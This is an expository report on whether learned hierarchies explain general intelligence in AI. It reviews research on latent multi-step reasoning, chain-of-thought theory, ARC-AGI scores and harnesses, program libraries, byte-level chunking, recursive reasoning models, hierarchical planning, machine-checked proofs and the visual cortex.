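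Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that networks develop additive representations of this kind when trained on many different combinations, but not when trained on more pictures of the same combinations. They proved that such a representation allows perfect generalisation from few combinations. Two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they have only part of this structure.

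Redhardt and colleagues also found that a network's internal activity can indicate how well it will generalise. They trained a simple linear formula to identify the active modules from the network's hidden layers. The more accurately the formula did this, the better the network handled new combinations, and the relationship was very close. It was looser in four image generators, where the formula's accuracy in identifying the requested items, such as a panda, a melon and a shirt, accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success between types of request. This modestly supports the idea that the parts of a network can help predict its behaviour.

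Nobody knows the complete list of modules for photographs or ordinary text, so nobody can check whether the training data connect them all. Redhardt and colleagues say that finding suitable training data for such cases remains an open problem.

### Two steps without writing anything down

To answer a question such as "Who created the programming language that Kevin likes best?", a model has to identify the language and then recall who created it. The Dallas example shows that a model can combine two facts internally in this way, but a correct answer alone is weak evidence that it did so, because the question's subject and its answer may have appeared together in its training text.

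*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by teaching models, including GPT-4o, invented facts that can't have appeared in any earlier text. Without written reasoning, the models could combine an invented fact with a natural one they already knew, but not with another invented fact. One plausible explanation is that each fact is available only in certain layers, so a model can't look up the second fact if the signal has already passed that fact's layers by the time the first lookup finishes.

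In late 2026 Allen-Zhu and Li reported an even simpler test, in which the prompt contains all the facts. A prompt might give the birth years of Ann, Ben and Cal, say that Dee, Eve and Fay were each born in the same year as one of them, and then ask when Dee was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. The researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text. None of the models reliably beat guessing, though the largest transformers answered about half the questions correctly when the prompt contained nothing else. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

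The best commercial models are much better at two-step questions. Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, correctly answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions in one set and 34 per cent of the three-step ones. GPT-6 Astra is much better than the model before it. Training aimed at the problem also works. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains a model to carry out intermediate steps in its internal state. On two-step questions, the trained model came close to the accuracy of written reasoning and took less time. The ability to combine facts without written reasoning therefore seems to depend on both scale and training, and not just on having enough layers.

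### Why writing helps

A transformer with 80 layers can perform at most 80 layers' worth of dependent computation before it produces its next token. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but a long enough calculation in which each step depends on the previous result will need more layers than the model has. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this limit by proving that fixed-depth transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can also solve.

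In a shell game with five cups, someone hides a ball under one cup and then repeatedly swaps the cups. If a standard conjecture in computer science is right, no transformer of fixed depth can work out in a single pass where the ball ends up after an arbitrarily long list of swaps. The task is easy if the transformer writes down the new order of the cups after each swap, because each line then requires only one small step from the line before.

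Each token a model writes carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, so an 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 80,000 layers of dependent computation. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

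A model can use silent and written composition together. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that one that takes two steps internally for each step it writes could reason twice as deeply in text of the same length.

The claim about hierarchy is usually about a network's layers, with letters represented in one and words in another. When a model writes out its reasoning, part of the hierarchy may be in the text. A model that proves a lemma, writes it down and later uses it in a larger proof is composing, but no unit in any layer needs to represent the lemma. A defender of the claim could reply that the model had to learn to write useful intermediate results and build on them. That is reasonable, but it changes the claim from one about learned layers to one about a layered network that repeatedly reads its own output.

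Written steps might also make a model's behaviour easier to predict, since a result too hard to compute in one pass has to appear in the text in some form. But people may not be able to read it in that form, and a model's account of its own method can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it explained how it had added two numbers.

### Puzzles and games with unknown rules

The ARC-AGI tests, begun by François Chollet, measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, notes that each puzzle has its own rule but that the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles need. ARC-AGI-1 is therefore a fairly direct test of whether a system can recombine concepts it has learned.

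ARC-AGI-3, introduced in March 2026, uses games instead. The player sees a grid and some permitted actions, but no instructions or stated goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also new to the game. A player scores 100 per cent by completing every level at least as efficiently as the human standard.

In March 2026, Eponon and colleagues argued that neural networks cannot guarantee systematic reasoning, citing large models' persistent difficulty with ARC puzzles. That evidence is now out of date. In November, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 scored within a few points of it on all three.

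Entrants in the foundation's annual competition must work with limited computing power and no internet access. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 winning score on ARC-AGI-2 as 24 per cent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 per cent in the contest whose results appeared on December 4, and that the winner scored 91.25 per cent.

A model can do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small at 81.7 per cent on the puzzles and 2.55 per cent on the games. The games also require exploring, choosing a goal and remembering what happened many moves ago.

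Memory greatly affected performance on ARC-AGI-3. The software around a model, often called a harness, determines what the model can keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness passes on only the notes that the model writes. A second harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at maximum effort the model scored 62.7 per cent with the first harness and 98.6 per cent with the second.

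Zeng, Wang and colleagues report an even larger difference in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. They didn't change the model's weights. The comparison slightly favours their harness, because games with scores below 80 got a second attempt at higher effort and the better score counted.

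| Model | Score with the standard harness | Score with a fuller harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 95.4% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

GPT-6 Astra also tended to turn games into compact rules without a harness that required it. ARC Prize found that it described the mechanics as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence of recombination, because the model had to assemble the rules while playing, without being told them. The rules were partly in text, where the model could store and revise them.

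### Open problems in mathematics

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78 per cent on the games ARC Prize uses for its official results. It had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old claim that a certain kind of network always has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company as puzzled by the contrast. Its researchers found that the score tripled when they kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories, an effect whose size the company had not predicted.

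Faisal also mentions two later proofs. One is OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, and the other is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. ARC Prize's organisers think both proofs drew on the same abilities that its games require. Faisal lists these abilities as finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring.

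These results are hard to explain as recall, since a proof of an open problem can't be in the training data. Memorised calculations don't seem enough either, because a long proof combines definitions and earlier results in a particular order, and one bad step can ruin it. The models must be combining known methods in ways that nobody had recorded.

That doesn't settle how far models can go beyond their training. *ARC Prize 2025* argued that AI reasoning still depended on how well a model's knowledge covered the subject, which is close to the condition Redhardt and colleagues found in their artificial tasks. Mathematics may be unusually well suited to recombination because its enormous literature connects its methods to one another. It also suits reinforcement learning because people or programs can check many of the answers. Proofs about networks, fluids and the Riemann hypothesis show great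 range within one subject, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show the same kind of system learning unfamiliar games. Together they are good evidence of generality, but weaker evidence about subjects with few written examples or no clear way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

ARC Prize is preparing the ARC-AGI-4 test for early 2027. Faisal says it will focus on tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones, though the two may be hard to tell apart if most new ideas are combinations of old ones.

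### Which ingredient is responsible?

The most general AI systems so far contain learned representations in many layers. They also use huge amounts of training data and computing power, reinforcement learning, written reasoning, search, tools and external memory. Researchers have to change one ingredient at a time to find out how much of these systems' success comes from the layers.

General-purpose models have recombined what they have learned most clearly when given memory and surrounding software, known as a harness. In comparisons of harnesses that keep the model's weights fixed, scores rise by 30 to 82 points. This counts against the view that the learned layers are sufficient on ARC-AGI-3, since the same layers do much worse without the added software. But a harness achieves little without a capable model, and results vary by model. With the standard harness, Faisal reports that Claude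 Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8 per cent.

Other researchers have trained models without large-scale pretraining. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, later reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Neither model is general, since each can do only ARC puzzles. These results show that some recombination is possible without enormous scale and that a respectable ARC score doesn't require general intelligence.

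A program without neural networks provides a useful baseline. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes one that searches for the shortest set of rules that fits each puzzle, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard, above the winner's 24 per cent. A score in the teens is therefore not evidence of learned hierarchies, and search adds something that the winning network lacked.

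The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. The ideal test would compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools, memory and time to think. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 per cent on the one for ARC-AGI-3. It combines an openly available language model with agents that write and test programs, files that store what the agents have learned, and, in some submissions, weights trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the system's success to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

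Testing the claim about hierarchy requires a different comparison, between a deep model and a shallow one with the same number of parameters, data, training and tools. Researchers have found large advantages for depth on artificial data. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison at the scale of a leading model, probably because it would mean training a very expensive model that researchers expect to be worse. A smaller comparison would still be informative if each model were tested twice, once answering immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. If the shallow model caught up when it wrote out its reasoning, the benefit would come from composing in steps, and layers would be only one way to do that. If it stayed behind however much it wrote, that would be much better evidence that the layers themselves matter.

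## Systems designed as explicit hierarchies

When designers build a hierarchy into a system, they don't have to search the finished network for one. They can also remove it and measure how much worse the system performs. This test takes far fewer resources with a small puzzle solver than with a leading language model. Researchers have run several such tests since 2025, and the hierarchy has often mattered less than its designers thought.

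### Reading distorted letters

The company Vicarious built the recursive cortical network (RCN) to recognise objects from only a few examples. RCN's best-known test used CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites show to keep automated programs out.

RCN starts with built-in assumptions about objects, which Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) calls "scaffolding", whereas an ordinary vision network starts with random weights and no such assumptions. RCN's designers decided in advance that an object has an outline and a surface, both separate from the background. Low-level features represent short pieces of outline, and higher-level features represent arrangements of those pieces, up to a whole letter. Pooling nodes let each piece shift a little, and sideways connections between neighbouring pieces keep the shifts consistent. If the top of a stroke moves left, for example,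 the next part has to move roughly with it. This lets a letter stretch a long way while its outline stays connected.

According to *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), RCN learned the particular shapes of letters from clean examples in representative fonts, not distorted ones. *Projection* (2021) describes how RCN reads an image. A pass up the hierarchy generates candidate letters, and a pass back down checks whether each candidate accounts for the marks. This also determines which strokes belong to which letter, which partly addresses the binding problem.

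George, Lehrach and colleagues (2017) report in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* that one RCN model read 66.6 per cent of reCAPTCHA images correctly and 57 to 64 per cent of images from three other kinds of CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA is considered useless once a program can read 1 per cent of its images. They also report that RCN beat deep networks at reading text in photographs while using 300 times less training data.

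A year later, a plain network did better on the same reCAPTCHA images. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018) had only 500 labelled images, 475 for training and 25 for validation. Their network misread 12.3 per cent of the test strings, against 33.4 per cent for RCN and 12.6 per cent for people, and it had to distinguish capitals from small letters, which RCN did not. When a smaller version was trained without distorted copies of the images, its error rose from 12.9 to 21.7 per cent. Those copies are also a form of scaffolding, because they train the network to treat a stretched letter as the same letter.

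So learning from few examples didn't require a built-in hierarchy here. RCN may still cope better with changes that are absent from the training data. When Vicarious widened the spacing between letters, a convolutional network's accuracy fell and RCN's held up. Yousef and colleagues trained and tested on images from the same source, so they didn't test how well their system handles such changes.

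### A growing library of programs

Kevin Ellis and colleagues' *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that builds its hierarchy out of programs. Each task is given as a few examples of inputs and outputs. While "awake", the system searches for a short program that fits the examples, and a neural network suggests which pieces to try first. It also has two kinds of "sleep". In one, it adds useful fragments that recur in its successful programs to a library. In the other, it trains the neural network on solved tasks and on "dreams", which, as *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) explains, are new tasks made by combining library functions at random.

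Suppose one task is to double every number in a list. A program for it might read:

if (empty list) nothing (join (double (first list)) (again (rest list)))

This program returns nothing if the list is empty. Otherwise it doubles the first number, does the same to the rest of the list, and joins the results. It has 11 symbols, not counting brackets. A program that adds one to every number is identical except that "add-one" replaces "double". If DreamCoder leaves a gap at that point and stores the rest of the program as a function, which programmers call *map*, the two programs shrink to "map double" and "map add-one".

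Whether the function is worth storing depends on the total length. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the rule as

total = length of library + sum of the lengths of the programs written with it

With one program, storing *map* raises the total from 11 symbols to 13. With two programs it cuts the total from 22 to 15, and with ten from 110 to 31. (DreamCoder measures length in bits, but the trade-off is the same.)

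The function also makes later searches shorter. These programs use ten symbols, so there are 100 billion sequences of 11 symbols. With *map* added, there are only 121 sequences of two. This comparison exaggerates the reduction, because most of the long sequences aren't valid programs, but it shows how a library can make a hard task feasible. New functions can also call older ones. On list tasks, DreamCoder built a function that finds the largest number, used it in another that finds the *n*th largest, and used that one to sort lists.

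A plain network trained on the same tasks would learn to turn inputs directly into outputs, and might fail on longer lists, as Lake and Baroni's networks did on longer commands. The program "map double" works on a list of any length because *map* does the same thing every time a program calls it. But people have to supply the starting symbols and a set of tasks that share useful fragments.

Later systems kept the library and improved the search. Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues introduced in 2023, extracts fragments at least a thousand times faster than DreamCoder. LILO, which Gabriel Grand and colleagues introduced the same year, uses a language model to write candidate programs and give the extracted functions readable names. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* applies the length rule to the meanings of events and reports finding primitives much like those the linguist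 and AI researcher Roger Schank had proposed by hand.

Other designers have written concepts directly into a hierarchy. Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, proposed a hierarchy for general intelligence in which each concept has a single top-level node with links down to its parts. The only prototype compared Wikipedia articles, so it hardly tests the proposal. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, describe a simulated household assistant that represents objects by attributes that people have validated and forms concepts from attributes that often occur together. If a user usually eats oranges in the afternoon and there are none, the assistant can offer apples instead of chips. They report that it consistently beat language-model baselines at identifying which object a user meant. Users can inspect and correct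 its concepts, but the task is narrow.

### Finding the chunks in text

Most language models use a list of tokens that a separate program fixes before training, usually by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs, so training can't change the lowest level of the hierarchy. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, which removes this step.

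H-Net takes in raw bytes, which in English text are single characters. A small network turns each byte into a list of numbers, and H-Net then scores the chance that a new chunk begins at position *t*:

p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

Here *q* and *k* are learned summaries of the current byte and the previous one, and *cos* measures their similarity from −1 to 1. A new chunk begins when the score is at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, so the chunk continues, while a similarity of −0.4 gives a score of 0.7, so a new chunk begins. A larger network processes one list of numbers per chunk, and a third network uses the results to predict the next byte. The larger network can itself be an H-Net, which adds a second level of chunks.

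Each cut is a yes-or-no decision, so gradient descent can't train it directly. H-Net works around this by blending each chunk with the one before it, and it blends more when the score is less certain.

With the same data and computing power, an H-Net with one level of chunks outperformed a Transformer that read standard tokens. Two levels did better still, matching a token-based Transformer twice the size. The gains were largest where standard tokens work badly, as in Chinese, computer code and DNA. This is good evidence that an extra level can make learning more efficient. Some of the benefit comes from running the large network once per chunk instead of once per byte, which saves computation that designers can use to make the network larger. The points where H-Net divides the text are easy to see, but the numbers that represent a chunk are no easier to interpret than those in other networks.

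### Two modules at two speeds

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), and online discussions of it drew more than four million views. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took their inspiration from brain regions that work at different speeds. HRM has a slow module, H, intended for abstract planning, and a fast one, L, intended for detailed work. If *x* is the puzzle and *z* the state of a module, each cycle consists of

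z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

HRM reads its answer from H alone. Wang and colleagues argue that a single looping network settles too early, so further steps change nothing. In HRM, each update of H gives L a new starting point, so later steps continue to have an effect.

In the published version, each cycle updates L twice and H once, and each pass runs two cycles, making six updates. The model can make up to 16 passes, with each later one starting from the state where the previous one ended. Both modules have four layers, so a model with only 27 million parameters can perform up to 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers of computation. During training, the model gives an answer and is corrected after every pass.

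HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 after training on about a thousand tasks, most of them in hundreds of altered copies. A plain Transformer of the same size scored 21 per cent and zero. HRM also solved 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and 74.5 per cent of large mazes, while the Transformer solved none of either. After training, H's activity varied in about three times as many directions as L's, but an untrained copy showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues note that this is only a correlation.

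HRM tests whether it helps to have a slow process direct a fast one, so its levels aren't quite the ones in the claim about intelligence. Nothing makes a unit in H stand for an arrangement of units in L, the way the pair *to* stands for an arrangement of letters. The jump from 21 to 40.3 per cent came from two changes at once, the pair of modules and the mechanism that sets the number of passes.

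### Taking the hierarchy out

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tests how much HRM's two-module hierarchy contributes to its performance. ARC Prize first ran HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It then replaced both modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system unchanged. The Transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

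Repeated passes made a much larger difference. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training. A model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both got only one pass in the test. The corrections during training evidently improved the network's first attempt.

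ARC Prize also found that HRM depends heavily on training with the test puzzles' worked examples. Trained on those examples alone, it still scored 31 per cent. Each puzzle has its own identifying code, and HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training data. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports the same dependence in a successor to HRM, which scored zero without the right code. Neither model is therefore much evidence about general intelligence.

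That successor is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won the top paper award in the 2025 contest, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced HRM's two modules with one two-layer network that has about a quarter as many parameters. TRM scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, more than HRM but far below today's leading models. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation, which makes no reference to levels, H's state is the current answer and L's is the working that led to it. The Sudoku results partly support this explanation.

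| Version | Hard Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM: one network, answer and working | 87.4% |
| Two networks, answer and working | 82.4% |
| One network, seven states | 77.6% |
| One network, one state | 71.9% |

Adding a second network or extra states made TRM worse, but merging its answer with its intermediate working made it worse still. Some separation between the two seemed to help, whether or not it is called a hierarchy.

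Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, suspected that what helps is the delay before results reach the answer. Their model has one state *s* and one rule:

s ← (1 − a) s + a × (new output)

The rate *a* varies across the state. Where *a* is 1, the state keeps only the latest output, and where it is 1/49, an output from 30 steps ago still has 54 per cent of its original weight. The model takes its answer only from the slower half of the state. This version solved 3.8 percentage points more of the Sudoku puzzles than TRM with the same number of parameters, and its ARC-AGI-1 score was 5.4 points higher than TRM's published score. So the two levels are unnecessary on these puzzles, but a range of speeds seems useful.

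How researchers train such models can matter more than either. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of parameters. Separate modules were slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting the Game of Life, and shared ones were better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. In another experiment, changing only which of the repeated updates received the training signal raised accuracy from 18 to 71 per cent on arithmetic puzzles with larger results than any in training. The final model, which has one shared module and limits how far each update can move the state, scored 59.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) tested adding another level instead and found no consistent gain, but the budget was so small that none of the models solved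 many puzzles.

The labels "planner" for H and "worker" for L are also a poor guide to what the modules do. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, interfered with each module of HRM as it worked. On Sudoku, the developing solution is mainly in H, as expected, since H holds the answer. On mazes, contrary to these labels, the developing path is mainly in L. Copying L's state from a different maze made about half the paths invalid, while copying H's had little effect until the last step. Rodrigues and Kang could also read facts such as broken Sudoku rules from H with about 90 per cent accuracy, but deleting the directions that carried those facts did no more harm than deleting random ones.

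Two language models, however, provide evidence that the two-level design helps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scaled HRM up to a billion parameters in *HRM-Text*. The model scored 60.7 per cent on a broad knowledge test and 84.5 per cent on school mathematics, while an ordinary Transformer with the same training method and computing budget scored 53.2 and 75.1. Part of that gain could come from looping alone, but HRM also did well against models that loop without two levels, and a billion-parameter version of TRM was unstable in training. Separate modules may help more with language than with puzzles. Several members of the team designed HRM, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

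The second case is weaker. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) reports a loss of 3.9 for a two-speed model and 6.6 for a looping model with one speed and fewer parameters. It also reports that a one-speed model of matching size stalled too. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, a model with a loss of 6.6 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 700 equally likely tokens. That model seems not to have trained properly, so beating it is weak evidence for hierarchy.

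### Plans within plans

Hierarchy has an older use in planning. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the standard version for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Their version uses *options*, courses of action that each specify where they can start, how to choose actions while they run, and how likely they are to stop in each situation. For example, "go to the door" is an option that may take ten steps.

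If a robot can move in four directions and needs 60 steps to reach its goal, it has about 10³⁶ possible sequences of moves. If it instead chooses among four options that last ten steps each, it makes only six choices, and there are 4,096 possible sequences. The best route may not be among them, and somebody has to supply good options unless the program learns them. Programs can learn options by gradient descent, but the hierarchy tends to collapse, so that one option handles the whole task or every option stops after a single step.

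Ofir Nachum and colleagues investigated in 2019 why hierarchical methods sometimes do so well. They found that, as with HRM, most of the benefit came from something that accompanied the hierarchy, in this case better exploration. A program that commits to a subgoal for several steps travels further than one that changes direction at every step, and covers more of its surroundings. Simpler methods that explored in a similar way, without a hierarchy, performed about as well.

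Yann LeCun proposed a more ambitious design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He would stack several predictive models, each of which forecasts a learned summary of the world instead of every pixel. The lowest would predict the next moment in detail, and the higher ones would predict further ahead in less detail. To travel from New York to Paris, the top level might plan to reach the airport and board a flight. Each step would become the goal of the level below, down to the muscle movements for standing up.

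Several working systems have implemented parts of this design. Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Director (2022) learns from images alone. Its manager policy picks a goal every eight steps, and its worker policy chooses actions to reach it. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) trained on more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could plan the movements of robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories. It predicts at only one time scale, so when the task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, people gave it pictures of the intermediate goals that a higher level would otherwise have supplied. Figure's Helix (2025) controls a humanoid robot with a large model that updates seven to nine times a second and a small one that updates 200 times a second. By late 2026 developers were also running teams of language-model agents, in which one agent can split up a job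 and pass the pieces to others as written instructions.

All these designs are weak where the levels meet. A plan to "reach the airport" counts as successful whether or not the traveller has a passport, but the next step works only with one. In Rosas and colleagues' terms, the upper level isn't closed, because it omits a detail that affects its future. Adding "with a passport" fixes this case, but the planner still has no list of the other details that might matter.

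### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians deal with this problem by stating exactly what each part of an argument proves. They split a large proof into lemmas, smaller results that later steps can use. In a proof language such as Lean, they write every lemma precisely enough for a small program, the checker, to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

The square of an odd number is odd. This lemma implies that if *n*² is even, *n* must be even, since an odd *n* would have an odd square. This second proof uses only the lemma's statement, so anyone can replace the lemma's own proof without rechecking the results that depend on it. If someone had proved the lemma only for odd numbers above ten, the checker would reject the second proof, which needs the lemma to hold for every odd number.

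Each of these checks covers a single step, but if every step follows from earlier ones, the conclusion follows from the axioms, however many steps there are. Errors therefore don't accumulate as they did in the long multiplications that Dziri and colleagues studied.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on one interface between two very different arguments. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Ken Ribet showed that a solution would produce a certain type of curve that lacks a property called modularity. Andrew Wiles then completed the proof in the 1990s, with Richard Taylor's help, by showing that all curves of that type are modular, so there can be no solution. Each argument can be understood without the other, but both must use exactly the same definitions of "modular" and of the type of curve.

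Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September 2026. Its paper *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The classification states that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages by many authors. Georges Gonthier and colleagues had checked one early part of it, the Feit–Thompson theorem, by computer in 2012. Axiom reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, formalized the whole proof in 24 days and found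 errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The guarantee holds only if the checker works and the final statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a careless author can prove something other than what they intended. People still have to read the theorem and its definitions, but not the thousands of lemmas underneath.

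Learned features have no statements of this kind. The name of the "Texas" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku only summarises examples. It doesn't specify which inputs must activate the feature, how strongly, or what later features can depend on when it is active. Researchers can prove some exact facts about small networks, such as that no change to a particular image below a certain size will alter its label. But to prove that a feature detects Texas, they would first have to define in numbers what counts as a mention of Texas, and people train networks largely because nobody can write such definitions.

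The AI systems that write such proofs are made of learned features, and nobody can predict which lemmas they will try. Nobody needs to, because the checker can reject any step that fails, whatever produced it. The same arrangement can work for other tasks if people can state exactly what counts as success. Nobody has written such a statement for Loosemore's example, a machine that is reliably good for humanity.

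## Evidence from the brain

People who expect general intelligence to come from a learned hierarchy cite the brain more than any engineered system. The brain learns a very wide range of tasks, nobody programmed it, and the part that handles vision appears to be organized in levels. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI*, for example, describes the brain as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the one below, and uses this as a model for general intelligence. The strength of the argument depends on how accurate that description is.

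### From edges to animals

Signals from the eyes enter the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, mainly at the primary visual cortex (V1). The main route for recognising objects runs from there through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two kinds of cell in V1. Simple cells respond to an edge at one angle in one place, while complex cells respond to such an edge anywhere in a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells. Further along the route, cells respond to more complicated shapes and keep responding despite larger changes in position and size.

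Riesenhuber and Poggio extended this scheme to the whole route, and Serre (2006), in *Learning a Dictionary of Shape-Components in Visual Cortex*, developed their model much further. It alternates between layers that compose and layers that pool. A composing unit compares its inputs *x* with a stored pattern *w* and responds with

y = exp( −Σ(w_j − x_j)² / 2σ² )

where σ sets how loose the match can be. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the unit stores a corner, made of a vertical edge and a horizontal edge that both have strength 1. It responds with 1 to a clear corner, 0.61 if one edge has half strength, and 0.14 if one edge is missing. A pooling unit takes the responses of units that store the same pattern at slightly different positions and sizes, and passes on only the largest. Smale and colleagues' formula does the same thing when it keeps the smallest distance.

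The middle layers learn without labels, by storing fragments of natural photographs. Serre counted 23 million units in a version for images of 160 by 160 pixels, but most of them are copies. Three of the layers have about 2,000 types of unit each, and the two largest repeat each type about 5,000 times across positions and sizes. The model therefore stores roughly 6,000 fragments, plus 150 example images at the top, rather than the 23 million patterns Porter assumed. This makes the growth that worried Porter and Loosemore less alarming, because a larger image needs more copies but not necessarily more patterns. A brain would still need neurons for all the copies, and it has no obvious way to transfer a learned pattern from one place to another.

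Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007), in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, compared the model with 24 people at judging whether greyscale pictures contained an animal. Half of the 1,200 pictures did. Each picture appeared for 20 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 30 and then visual noise for 80, which was meant to block signals returning from higher areas. The researchers trained the model on a random half of the pictures, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. People were right 80 per cent of the time and the model 82 per cent.

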